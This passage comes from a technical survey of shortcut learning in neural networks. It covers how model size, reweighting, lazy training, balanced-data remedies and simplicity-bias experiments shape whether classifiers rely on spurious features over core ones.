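A small model that relied on the shortcut would misclassify minority examples it lacks the capacity to memorise. Reweighting increases the loss from those errors, so training favours the core features. A large model can use the shortcut and memorise the minority examples. Reweighting then makes no difference in the long run, because a linear model that can fit all the data converges to the max-margin solution however the examples are weighted.

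The max-margin solution is the one that needs the shortest weight vector, and memorising an example adds length. We can therefore roughly predict which feature a large model will use by counting the examples it would have to memorise. In the synthetic data, averaging the core coordinates gives the label plus noise, and the result has the wrong sign for about 16% of examples. The spurious coordinates are much less noisy. A model that uses the core features would have to memorise about 480 of the 3,000 examples, whereas a model that uses the shortcut would have to memorise only the 300 in the minority. With groups of equal size, the shortcut would require memorising 1,500. (This count leaves out examples that the core features classify correctly by too small a margin.)

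Sagawa and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this account. When the groups were equal in size, large models had lower worst-group error than all the small ones. Large models also did better when the spurious feature was noisier than the core feature or was replaced by random noise.

They also prove a version of the result for a linear classifier with one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and many noise coordinates. The proof again compares how much memorisation each feature would require. If the minority makes up at most 1 in 2,001 examples and the shortcut is nearly free of noise, worst-group error is at least 2/3 once there are enough noise coordinates. With no noise coordinates, reweighted training can keep it below 1/4. Training for longer does not fix the failure, because the theorem describes the classifier that gradient descent converges to.

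Discarding majority examples until all groups are equally large reduces the number of examples that a model relying on the core features would have to memorise. On CelebA this left only 3.4% of the training data, but a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%, ten percentage points lower than that of the best small network trained on the full dataset with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

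### Size under plain training

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, networks of every size did badly on the worst group under plain training. Increasing the size therefore did not create the reliance on the shortcut, but it did remove the benefit of reweighting.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) examined plain training more widely in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, using image and language networks of many depths and widths. Larger networks did not do worse on the worst group in any setting they tested. Among networks pre-trained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a data set of sentence pairs. On Waterbirds, the pre-trained ResNet-152's worst-group error was about 18% lower than the pre-trained ResNet-18's. Size made little difference for networks trained from scratch, which suggests that the improvement comes from better pre-trained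 features and not from capacity alone.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared four ResNets with 18 to 101 layers on seven data sets and also found that larger networks were not consistently more accurate for the worst-off group. They did tend to be slightly more accurate overall.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that ordinary classifiers make poor use of extra capacity when the test data differ from the training data. The paper also tests generative classifiers, which learn what the inputs of each class look like and choose the class that best explains a new input. Larger generative classifiers did better on satellite images and online comments, but on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, a model 5.5 times as large did significantly worse on data from a different source. The paper attributes this to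 overfitting on limited training data.

A theoretical result also favours larger models. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) show that, under plain training, making an overparameterised random-feature model larger always reduces its error on the minority. However, the two groups in their data have the same distribution of inputs and differ only in how the output depends on the input. There is no separate spurious feature that the model could ignore, so the result doesn't contradict Sagawa and colleagues' theorem. In ordinary linear models, Maity and colleagues found that more parameters can increase minority error.

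### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from a difference in noise. In XOR detection, the network's output depends only on which of the four patterns an input contains, and only 15 combinations are possible, so even a very wide network can't memorise one decoy example separately from the others of its class. Sagawa and colleagues' inputs contain enough random detail for a large network to memorise every minority example.

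The datasets also differ in whether detecting more patterns helps a network. On a decoy set, additional detectors are useful because every pattern that helps to fit the data also helps on new inputs. In data with a strong shortcut, the feature that most easily fits most examples is the wrong one. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, changing the group sizes or the noise in the spurious feature was enough to reverse the effect of network size, which is good evidence that the data cause the difference.

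"Small" also means different things in the two studies. Brutzkus and Globerson compare networks that all fit the training set, and find that the larger ones reach a better solution. Sagawa and colleagues' best small models do well on the minority because they don't fit the training set. Their result is a reason to be wary of reaching zero training error on data with a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the smallest network able to fit the data would be the best choice.

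### Networks whose features barely change

If the initial weights are large enough, a wide network can fit its training data while its features hardly change. Researchers call this lazy training. The network then behaves like a kernel method whose kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Comparing lazy training with ordinary training shows which failures depend on feature learning.

A model can rely on shortcuts even when its features are fixed, as they were in Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds models. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the label grows. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that one lazy model, whose features stay nearly fixed, learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training.

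Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, explain how a fixed-feature model can learn a shortcut even when the label depends only on the core feature. They replace the core part of an input, such as a boat, with that of an unrelated input, such as a truck, and keep the blue background. If the model's output still correlates with the original label, the model relies on the background.

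Linear regression with more examples than weights does not rely on the shortcut on average, but adding a penalty on the length of the weight vector can make it do so. Suppose the label equals a core number, and a spurious number has a correlation of 0.9 with the core number. With plentiful data and no penalty, the weight is 1 on the core number and 0 on the spurious one. With a penalty of 0.05, the weights are about 0.82 and 0.15, because spreading the weight over both gives a shorter vector.

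Bombari and Mondelli prove that a random-feature network with far more neurons than training examples makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with the penalty

(2d/n)·r + (2d/p)·λ/μ²

Here n is the number of examples, d the number of coordinates in each of the two parts, p the number of neurons and λ the explicit penalty. Both r and μ depend on the activation function, and r is larger when that function is more nonlinear. With no explicit penalty, the network fits its training data exactly, but the first term remains and the network still relies on the shortcut. That term doesn't contain p, so adding more neurons makes no difference. This is consistent with the plateau that Sagawa and colleagues saw in their synthetic data, although they used a different loss. Ordinary two-layer networks trained with almost no penalty on coloured digits and on CIFAR-10 images also relied on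 the shortcut.

Tuning the penalty on ordinary test data can't remove this reliance. With enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest test loss lies in a range where a larger penalty still increases reliance on the shortcut. An earlier paper, *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024), studies noise memorisation in fixed-feature models. For parts of the input that have no relation to the label, it bounds how strongly the model associates them with the label of their training example, and this bound shrinks as test error falls. Lower test error is therefore evidence against noise memorisation, but it can occur together with greater reliance on a shortcut.

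Feature learning can reduce accuracy. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) found that fully connected networks classified images better with lazy training than when they learned features. When a network learns features from small initial weights, its neurons end up pointing in at most about one direction per training example. Each ReLU adds a kink to the output, so the learned function is less smooth than one built from fixed features pointing in all directions. Small deformations of an image rarely change its class, so a smooth function suits the task better.

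To quantify this, they studied random target functions on a sphere in d dimensions, with networks that fit all n training points. If the target is smooth enough, test error falls in proportion to n^(−β), where

- β = 2d/(d − 1) for lazy training with the NTK
- β = (d + 2)/(d − 1) for learned features

For d = 10, ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about 170 with lazy training, but by a factor of only about 22 with learned features. The two methods improve at the same rate when the target is rough. Petrini and colleagues derived these rates with asymptotic arguments and checked them in simulations, but did not prove them rigorously.

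The comparison reverses for targets that depend on only a few directions in the input, and for convolutional networks trained on images. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) also finds conditions that favour each method in networks without nonlinear activations. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies networks trained to decide whether two symbols are the same. Networks that learned features reached the best possible accuracy on new symbols after training on enough different symbols. Lazy networks relied on statistical differences between "same" and "different" pairs, and needed far more training data.

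## Proofs with a shortcut in the data: the simple feature grows first and suppresses the target

Models with fixed features can rely on a shortcut, but they can't be used to study how a shortcut affects which features a network learns. Two papers study networks whose neurons change direction during training, and prove that the network's response to the shortcut grows long before its response to the core feature. The network then predicts from the shortcut alone.

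The shortcut is easier to learn for a different reason in each paper. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies a shortcut that is stronger than the core feature, such as a large background behind a small bird. LaBonte and Muthukumar make the two features equally strong, but a linear rule can use the shortcut and cannot compute the target, which is XOR.

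### A strong shortcut in patch data

Each input in Deng and colleagues' model consists of three patches in random order. One patch holds the core feature, β_c·y·v_c, where y is the label, v_c is a unit vector and β_c is the feature's strength. Another holds the shortcut, β_s·b·v_s, with v_s perpendicular to v_c. The sign b equals y in a share α of the examples (the majority group) and −y in the rest. The third patch holds random noise. In the Waterbirds data, v_c would correspond to the bird and v_s to the background, and α is 0.95.

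The network applies each neuron's weights w to every patch, cubes the results and adds them up. Let g_c = w·v_c and g_s = w·v_s be one neuron's alignment with the two features. The shortcut patch then adds β_s³·b·g_s³ to the output, which supports the correct label if b equals y and opposes it otherwise. Averaged over the training set, the support is proportional to α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. The core patch always supports the correct label, so it has no such factor. While all outputs are close to zero, every example has a loss slope of ½, and the alignments grow at the rates

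dg_s/dt = (3/2) · β_s³ · (2α − 1) · g_s²

dg_c/dt = (3/2) · β_c³ · g_c²

As in Shen and colleagues' growth equations with q = 3, the squares come from the slope of the activation function. Strength is cubed, with two factors from the squared response and one from the size of the patch.

Suppose β_s = 1, α = 0.95 and β_c = 0.4. The factor for the shortcut is 1 · 0.9 = 0.9, and the factor for the core feature is 0.4³ = 0.064, about 14 times smaller. If the alignments g_s and g_c both start at 0.01, 1/g_s must fall from 100 to 1 before the neuron responds strongly to the shortcut. In that time 1/g_c falls only from 100 to 93, so the core alignment grows from 0.01 to 0.0108. The neuron's response is then 1 to the shortcut patch and less than a ten-millionth to the core patch.

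Deng and colleagues prove this outcome for gradient descent when the core feature is much weaker than the shortcut. After about 1/(η·β_s³·σ₀) steps, where η is the step size and σ₀ the initialisation scale, at least one neuron responds strongly to the shortcut, while every neuron's alignment with the core feature is still as small as at the start, up to logarithmic factors. The network predicts b for every input, so its test accuracy is α and its accuracy on the minority group is zero.

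The shortcut grows faster than the core feature when β_c³ is below β_s³·(2α − 1). With β_s = 1, this means a core strength below about 0.97 when α = 0.95, and below about 0.79 when α = 0.75. If the core feature is stronger than the shortcut, it grows faster however large the majority is. When the rates are close, the random starting alignments also matter.

In simulations, Deng and colleagues trained 40 neurons on 10,000 examples with α = 0.98, β_s = 1 and β_c = 0.2 until training converged. The network reached 97.7% test accuracy overall but 0% in the worst group. When they swapped the strengths β_s and β_c and left the group sizes unchanged, the network learned the core feature.

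*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* points out that shortcuts also cause problems for methods that select training examples by difficulty. These methods usually give each example a single score, which can't measure both the strength of its core feature and that of its shortcut.

### After the shortcut has grown

Deng and colleagues' theorem covers training only until the network first responds strongly to the shortcut. At that point, the network still misclassifies the minority examples in its training set, so training error is about 1 − α, not zero.

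The same equations roughly describe what happens next. As the majority examples gain a margin, their loss slopes shrink, while the slopes of the misclassified minority examples approach 1. With α = 0.95, the shortcut stops growing once the majority slope has fallen to 0.05 and the minority slope has risen to 0.95, because the two groups' effects on the shortcut then cancel.

The core alignment continues to grow, but at about a fifth of its earlier rate, because the average loss slope has fallen from 0.5 to 0.095. In the example above, it would take about 70 times as long as the shortcut did to reach 1. In that time the network might memorise the noise in the minority examples, which would remove most of the remaining gradient. The theorem doesn't cover this later period, so it doesn't show whether the failure is permanent.

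### Starting from balanced data

If α is ½, the factor 2α − 1 is zero, so the shortcut gets no gradient at the start of training, while the core feature grows as before. Deng and colleagues use this in a remedy called progressive data expansion. It first trains the network on a balanced subset, with every group cut to the size of the smallest, and then adds the remaining examples a few at a time.

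The method also uses momentum, which moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients. After the balanced stage, this average still contains gradients that favour the core feature, and Deng and colleagues argue that these gradients help it keep growing when the data become unbalanced again. They rely on an earlier theorem about different data for this claim, and prove only that the shortcut gets no gradient at the start of the balanced stage.

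On the synthetic data, worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to about 93%, but it reached only 74% when they added all the remaining data at once after the balanced stage. Resetting the momentum made little difference when they added the data gradually (92.5% against 93.0%). On Waterbirds, accuracy soon fell after a reset, so momentum may matter more there.

They also tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, where the classifier labels online comments as toxic or not. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, followed by average accuracy.

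| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 70.0% / 97.1% | 45.0% / 94.8% | 58.2% / 92.2% |
| Balanced subset only | 86.9% / 89.2% | 86.1% / 91.3% | 64.7% / 83.7% |
| Progressive data expansion | 90.3% / 92.4% | 91.0% / 92.0% | 71.5% / 86.3% |

On the two image sets, most of the improvement comes from balancing. The balanced subset contained 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA images. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that discarding most of CelebA's majority examples greatly reduced worst-group error. Gradually adding the other examples recovers some of the average accuracy lost to balancing and further raises worst-group accuracy.

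Progressive data expansion also trains faster than GroupDRO, a method that gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. On Waterbirds, progressive data expansion reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.3% after about nine passes through the data, while GroupDRO needed about 92 passes to reach 86.7%. Both methods require a group label for every training example.

These results are only weak evidence for the growth equations. The networks had been pre-trained on other data, so they didn't start from small random weights and may already have had useful detectors for birds and hair.

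### A linear shortcut next to an XOR target

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's data, the shortcut is no stronger than the core feature. Each input is a list of d signs, and the label is −x₁·x₂, so it is +1 when the first two signs differ. The shortcut is the third sign, x₃, which equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The other d − 3 signs are random. Inputs that start with (1, −1, 1) or (1, −1, −1) both have the label +1, but the first kind belongs to the majority and the second to the minority. If λ were ½, x₃ would carry no information about the label, and these would be the data for which Glasgow proved that SGD learns XOR.

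As in Glasgow's proof, SGD trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network on a fresh batch of examples at every step. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide each neuron's weights into four perpendicular components:

- the core component, which lies along (1, −1) in the first two coordinates if the neuron's output weight is positive, and along (1, 1) if it is negative
- the opposing component, which lies along the other of these two directions and so responds to the wrong class
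- the shortcut weight, which is the weight on x₃
- the remainder, which covers the d − 3 random signs

Suppose a neuron has a positive output weight and its first three weights are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. Its core component is (0.2, −0.2), its opposing component is (0.1, 0.1), and its shortcut weight is 0.2. A network that computes the target needs neurons in which the core component dominates. The proof follows all four components in every neuron through three phases of training.

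### How the shortcut gets a head start

At the start, all outputs are close to zero, and every example has the same loss slope. (The slope is 1 here, because the paper uses twice the usual logistic loss.) About half of the inputs activate any given neuron. Among those inputs, the shortcut agrees with the label in a share 1 − λ and disagrees in a share λ. One step of SGD therefore changes the neuron's shortcut weight by about

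η · a · (½ − λ)

where η is the step size and a is the neuron's output weight. Since α in Deng and colleagues' data corresponds to 1 − λ, this is the same dependence on group size as in their factor 2α − 1, apart from a constant.

The size of this change doesn't depend on the current shortcut weight. Even a neuron with a shortcut weight of zero starts to learn the shortcut, because x₃ on its own correlates with the label. Neither x₁ nor x₂ does, since each is equally often +1 and −1 in both classes. The core component therefore gets no gradient while it is zero, and otherwise grows at a rate proportional to its current size.

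Phase Ia is very short. Output weights start at size θ, the initialisation scale, while a typical shortcut weight starts at only about θ/√d. In about half of the neurons, the shortcut weight starts with the opposite sign to the output weight, so the shortcut pushes the neuron's output in the wrong direction. The steady change moves these shortcut weights through zero. With d = 10,000 and λ = 0.1, this takes about 0.025 units of training time (steps times step size).

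In Phase Ib, the shortcut weight and the output weight have the same sign and reinforce each other, because training both layers keeps the output weight about as large as the neuron's other weights combined. Let s be the size of the shortcut weight and c the length of the core component. Then

change in s per step ≈ η · (½ − λ) · (s + θ)

change in c per step ≤ constant · η · (c + θ·(log d)^C/√d)

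for some constant power C. Both equations allow exponential growth. The main difference is the added term, which is θ for the shortcut and smaller by a factor of about √d for the core component, if we ignore powers of log d.

With d = 10,000 and λ = 0.1, the shortcut weight grows from almost zero to 10θ in six units of time. The core component starts at about θ/100. In Glasgow's approximation, without a shortcut, it grows at a rate of about 0.4, which would take it to 0.11θ in the same time. The shortcut's rate is also ½ − 0.1 = 0.4, so its lead of about 90 to 1 comes almost entirely from the head start.

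Phase I lasts a time proportional to log log d, which is 2.2 for 10,000 coordinates and 2.6 for a million. By the end, the shortcut weight in every neuron is much larger than the other components, and the network's prediction equals x₃ for nearly every input.

### How a large margin suppresses the core feature

Phase II takes up most of the training time. A neuron is now active when x₃ has the same sign as its shortcut weight, and it then contributes about s² to the size of the output. The margin, y·f(x), is therefore close to +γ for every majority example and to −γ for every minority example, where γ is half the average of s² over all neurons. With ψ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the shortcut weight follows

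change in s per step ≈ η · s · [(1 − λ)·ψ(−γ) − λ·ψ(γ)]

The factor ψ(−γ) is half the loss slope of a majority example and determines how much gradient the example produces. It is 0.5 when γ is 0, 0.12 when γ is 2, and 0.007 when γ is 5. The shortcut grows more slowly as it fits the majority examples better, because they produce less and less gradient.

The same factor slows the learning of the core feature. The network already classifies majority examples correctly from x₃, so they no longer produce much gradient for any feature, even though they make up nearly all of the data and show the XOR pattern as clearly as minority examples do.

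A large shortcut weight also has a more direct effect on the neurons. Glasgow's proof shows that a core component grows through inputs for which x₁ and x₂ determine whether the neuron is active. Once the shortcut weight dominates, x₃ determines this almost alone, and such inputs become exponentially rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar combine both effects in the bound

change in c per step ≤ constant · η · [e^(−κγ)·s²·c + θ/(√d·log d)]

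where κ is a constant below 1 and s is the largest shortcut weight in the network. During Phase II, the core component grows by at most a power of log d, while the shortcut weight reaches a size of about √(log log d).

### What the theorem guarantees

Phase II ends when γ reaches a multiple of log log d. Training takes a number of steps proportional to log(d)/η to reach that point if the initial weights are as small as an inverse power of d, and somewhat fewer if they are larger. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, with high probability, accuracy at that point is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, for some constant C.

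With the larger initial weights, the network fails to learn XOR after training on a total of d times a power of log d examples. According to Glasgow, the same kind of network needs about that many examples to learn XOR with SGD when the data has no shortcut. With smaller initial weights, the theorem requires much larger batches, so the network trains on even more examples and still doesn't learn XOR.

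Every batch is new, so training error and test error are the same, about λ. The theorem requires λ to be well below 1/log d, so overall error tends to zero as d grows.

The condition on λ follows from the equation for s. When γ is log log d, the majority factor ψ(−γ) is about 1/log d, which is roughly 0.1 for 10,000 coordinates and 0.07 for a million. If λ were larger, the minority examples would outweigh the majority before the end of Phase II, and the shortcut would stop growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar need the condition only for Phase II, so their analysis of the head start also holds for a fixed λ.

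### When the minority keeps a fixed share

For a fixed λ, the shortcut reaches a balance point when (1 − λ)·ψ(−γ) equals λ·ψ(γ), which happens at

γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ)

With λ = 0.1, γ* is 2.2. At that margin, each majority example produces a ninth as much gradient as each minority example, but there are nine times as many majority examples, so the two groups' effects on the shortcut weight cancel.

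The effects on the core component don't cancel. The XOR rule is correct for both groups, so majority and minority examples both favour it, and the core component can continue to grow after the shortcut has stopped. LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate how long it takes to overtake the shortcut in an idealised model with a single neuron, whose output weight always equals its shortcut weight. At the balance point, the core component in this model grows exponentially at the rate

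R = 2λ(1 − λ)·γ*

If it starts with length c₀, it overtakes the shortcut weight, whose size is √γ*, after a time of

τ* = log(√γ*/c₀)/R

For λ = 0.1 and c₀ = 0.001, √γ* is 1.48 and R is 0.396, so τ* is log(1,482)/0.396, or about 18.5 units.

| Minority share λ | Margin at the balance point | Growth rate of the core component | Time until it overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.396 | 18.5 |
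| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.014 | 571 |

With a step size of 0.05, these times correspond to about 370, 1,700 and 11,400 steps. They exclude the time the shortcut takes to reach the balance point, which adds about 11 to 13 units if its weight starts at 0.01. In this model, the failure is always temporary if the minority has a fixed, nonzero share, but the delay becomes very long as that share shrinks. With no minority examples, R is zero and the core component never overtakes the shortcut.

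The calculation is a rough guide at best. The proof gives only an upper bound on the growth of the core component, but the idealised model treats a version of that bound as the actual growth. The model also ignores the core component's effect on the margins, although LaBonte and Muthukumar show that this changes the result by only a constant amount of time.

The formula also gives an implausible answer for weak shortcuts. With λ = 0.4, it predicts a crossing time of about 33 units, longer than for λ = 0.1, although the shortcut is much less reliable. This happens because the model ties the output weight to the shortcut weight, so a weak shortcut keeps the output weight small. A real neuron can build up its output weight through the core feature.

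### Separate neurons for the shortcut and the target

LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations with d = 100, ten neurons, and batches of 5,000 examples. With λ = 0.1, training went through the phases in the proof. First, the shortcut weights with the wrong sign passed through zero. Then all the shortcut weights grew exponentially, and later their growth slowed while the core components stayed small.

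With larger λ, the shortcut weights first grew and then shrank, and several neurons began to learn the core feature around step 500. In similar runs with 50 neurons, the average margin on the minority group was strongly negative for small λ. For larger λ, the margin improved during training until the network classified both groups perfectly.

These networks were far smaller than the theorem requires. It assumes well over (log d)⁵ neurons, which is already about 2,000 for d = 100. The phases therefore don't seem to depend on the theorem's exact conditions.

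The neurons divided into two groups, one with a large core component and a small shortcut weight, and the other with the reverse. More neurons learned the core feature when λ was larger, but some shortcut neurons remained. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had already seen this separation in experiments, where networks eventually learned the core function even with a shortcut that agreed with it in 99% of examples.

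The idealised model puts both features in the same neuron, so it doesn't capture this division of features between neurons. A neuron that the shortcut dominates is unlikely to develop a large core component, for the reason given above. In the simulations, the core feature instead grew in neurons with small shortcut weights. The network may therefore need spare neurons of this kind to recover, which the single-neuron model can't test.

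It is also unclear why the shortcut weights shrink. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that they overshoot the balance point and then fall back. In their idealised equations, however, the shortcut approaches the balance point without overshooting and falls below it only once the core component has grown. The growth of the core feature may therefore be the cause of the shortcut's decline rather than its result.

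The length of Phase I matters for some methods that try to correct the problem. Just Train Twice, for example, stops training a first network early and treats the misclassified examples as the minority group. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first network has to train at least until the end of Phase I, because before then its mistakes may have little to do with the shortcut.

### How far the XOR result extends

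The proof covers two-layer networks trained on data with one core feature and one shortcut. It depends on every input coordinate being +1 or −1, which lets LaBonte and Muthukumar write down the average gradients exactly. Normally distributed inputs would probably need new arguments, as Braun and Imaizumi found for XOR without a shortcut.

The theorem uses batches of well over d·(log d)⁶/θ² examples, so each step is close to a step of exact gradient descent on the whole distribution. Practitioners use much smaller batches, which could weaken the shortcut. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* (2026) proves for linear models that SGD reduces reliance on shortcuts, and that the effect is stronger with smaller batches and larger step sizes. Its experiments found the same effect in deep networks. Exact gradient descent did not reduce the reliance and sometimes increased it.

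The most important restriction for the question of zero training error is that every step uses fresh examples. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's setting, the network can't memorise minority examples, because it never sees the same one twice. New minority examples keep producing a large gradient, which allows the core feature to recover for a fixed λ. Practitioners usually train on the same examples many times. A large network can then memorise the minority examples, and the core feature may stay small even though training error is zero. Sagawa and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can last in a linear model, but neither Deng and colleagues' theorem nor LaBonte and Muthukumar's covers this failure in networks that learn features.

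## Controlled experiments that offer a network a simple feature and a complex one

The proofs about shortcuts cover two-layer networks on data simple enough for exact calculation. Experiments can run similar tests on deeper networks and images. Researchers build inputs in which two features predict the label, one simpler than the other, and train a network on them. At test time they randomise one feature by replacing it with the same feature from a randomly chosen input. The network relied on that feature if accuracy falls to chance, and ignored it if accuracy stays the same.

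Networks in these experiments often rely on the simpler feature, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Whether this is a mistake depends on the data. If both features perfectly predict the label, a network that uses only one still classifies every training example correctly.

### Networks that ignore a perfectly predictive feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built inputs from two kinds of coordinates. In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In a k-slab coordinate, the two classes alternate in k separate bands. A 3-slab, for example, has negative examples in the middle and positive ones on both sides. They measure a feature's complexity by how many linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as well as possible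 using that feature. A linear coordinate needs one piece, a 5-slab needs four and a 7-slab needs six.

Each input had 50 such coordinates, which they rotated at random so that no feature corresponded to a single input number. They also made images by stacking a handwritten digit from MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR10. Images in one class combined a 0 with a car, and images in the other combined a 1 with a truck.

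They report the AUC, a measure of how well the network's outputs separate the two classes, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Simple feature | Complex features | AUC with the simple feature randomised | AUC with the complex features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear coordinate | 49 5-slabs | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab | 49 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST digit | CIFAR10 photograph | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

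The slab experiments used fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The image experiments used four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet-50. Randomising the complex features barely changed even the sizes of the outputs, so the networks were about as confident when 49 features contradicted the one they used.

The networks could have learned the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs. On the photographs alone, a GoogLeNet reached 95.4%. Networks also relied on the simple feature when there were 249 complex ones, and with other activation functions, with dropout, and with initial weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size.

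### Why the linear coordinate wins

Shah and colleagues prove a version of this result for a two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer is trained. The first coordinate of each input equals the label. The second, a 3-slab, is 0 in negative examples and +1 or −1 with equal probability in positive ones. All other coordinates are noise.

At each step, a neuron's weight on the linear coordinate changes by about half the step size times the neuron's output weight, whatever its current value. Positive examples at +1 and −1 on the slab coordinate push the neuron's weight on that coordinate in opposite directions, and these effects cancel unless the neuron already responds more to one than to the other. The same difference gives a shortcut an early advantage over an XOR target.

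After about 4/η steps, where η is the step size, the linear coordinate alone brings every output close to the size at which the hinge loss becomes zero. The weight on the linear coordinate is then about √d times the weight on the slab, where d is the number of coordinates, and test error is close to zero. Taken literally, the proof's conditions require more than 10³⁰⁰ coordinates, so the proof explains the mechanism but doesn't cover the 50-coordinate experiments.

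Another of their experiments supports the idea of a head start. They trained a network on 7-slabs alone, then replaced an unused slab with a linear coordinate and continued training. The network began to use the linear coordinate but still relied partly on the slabs. When they started instead from weights halfway between this network and a random one, the network again learned to use only the linear coordinate.

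### A definition that does not require named features

Randomising a feature requires knowing where it is, which is rarely possible in ordinary images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, therefore define the bias through directions in the input. A network has it if three conditions hold:

- there is a small set of directions, far fewer than the input has coordinates
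- the output hardly changes when everything outside those directions is replaced with values from another input
- another network, trained only on what lies outside those directions, reaches high accuracy

They prove that such a bias arises for a broad class of data in which the coordinates are independent once the label is known. Only the first coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold, but at least one other separates them with a more complex boundary. If gradient flow on an infinitely wide two-layer network converges, and some technical conditions hold, half of the neurons end up computing a multiple of max(0, γx₁ + 1) and push the output towards +1. The other half compute the same multiple of max(0, −γx₁ + 1) and push it towards −1. Here γ is the smallest distance of x₁ from zero and must be at least 1. In the limit of training, the network therefore depends on x₁ alone,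 so more training wouldn't make it use the other coordinates.

Shah and colleagues measure margin as the distance between inputs and the decision boundary. They argue that a large-margin classifier would use both features, since an attacker would then have to change an input more to flip the prediction. Morwani and colleagues instead measure margin as the size of the output for a given total size of the weights, and in their theorem the max-margin network uses only x₁. Gradient descent can therefore maximise this second margin while inputs remain close to the decision boundary.

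Morwani and colleagues tested the definition on images. They used a pre-trained ResNet-50 to turn each image into a vector of 2,048 numbers, then trained a two-layer network on those vectors. They took the directions from the trained first-layer weights. For each test, they combined the part of one image's vector that lies along these directions with the remaining part of another image's vector.

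| Data | Directions | Accuracy on unmodified images | Agreement with the label of the image that supplied the directions | Agreement with the label of the image that supplied the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

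The values in the last column are close to chance, which is above 50% for Waterbirds because one class is much larger than the other. So a few of the 2,048 directions largely determine the predictions.

This is weaker evidence of simplicity than it seems, because with two classes every linear classifier depends on a single direction, even if that direction combines hundreds of useful features. The evidence therefore depends mostly on the third condition, that the remaining directions also predict the label. Morwani and colleagues report that networks trained on those directions reach high accuracy. But they kept the pre-trained ResNet-50 fixed, so the experiment tests which of its features the new layers use. It doesn't show what a network would learn from the images themselves.

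### A preference is not yet an error

The MNIST-CIFAR images don't determine the target, because "0 or 1" fits the labels as well as "car or truck". The stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way. The networks make almost no mistakes on new images from the same source, so the results above show a preference between two correct rules. The same is true of the theorems by Shah and colleagues and by Morwani and colleagues.

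The preference for simple features makes a network more vulnerable to altered inputs. Shah and colleagues tested this with adversarial training, which first changes each training input slightly in whatever way most increases the loss. Their data had ten 5-slabs with narrow gaps between the bands and ten 7-slabs with wider gaps. A network that used all 20 could withstand changes of size up to 0.62, but one that used only the 5-slabs could withstand no more than 0.30. Networks with 1,000 neurons per layer learned to withstand changes of 0.25, still using only the 5-slabs. Withstanding changes of 0.3 or more required the complex 7-slabs, and at those sizes training failed and accuracy stayed at 50%.

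On the MNIST-CIFAR images, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered inputs from about 0% to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs. (Their table gives accuracies of about 50% with the CIFAR10 half randomised, which would mean the opposite, so the column heading is probably wrong.)

### When the simple feature is sometimes wrong

An experiment can show an error if the simple feature gives the wrong label for some examples and the complex one doesn't. This design separates two properties defined in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023). Predictivity is the share of examples in which a feature gives the correct label. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. If predictivity alone determined which feature networks use, they would use the complex one here.

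Shah and colleagues made a linear coordinate uninformative in 10% of examples, so the best threshold on it was 95% accurate. The other 49 coordinates were 7-slabs, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 examples and, for each network, chose the best of 180 combinations of training settings.

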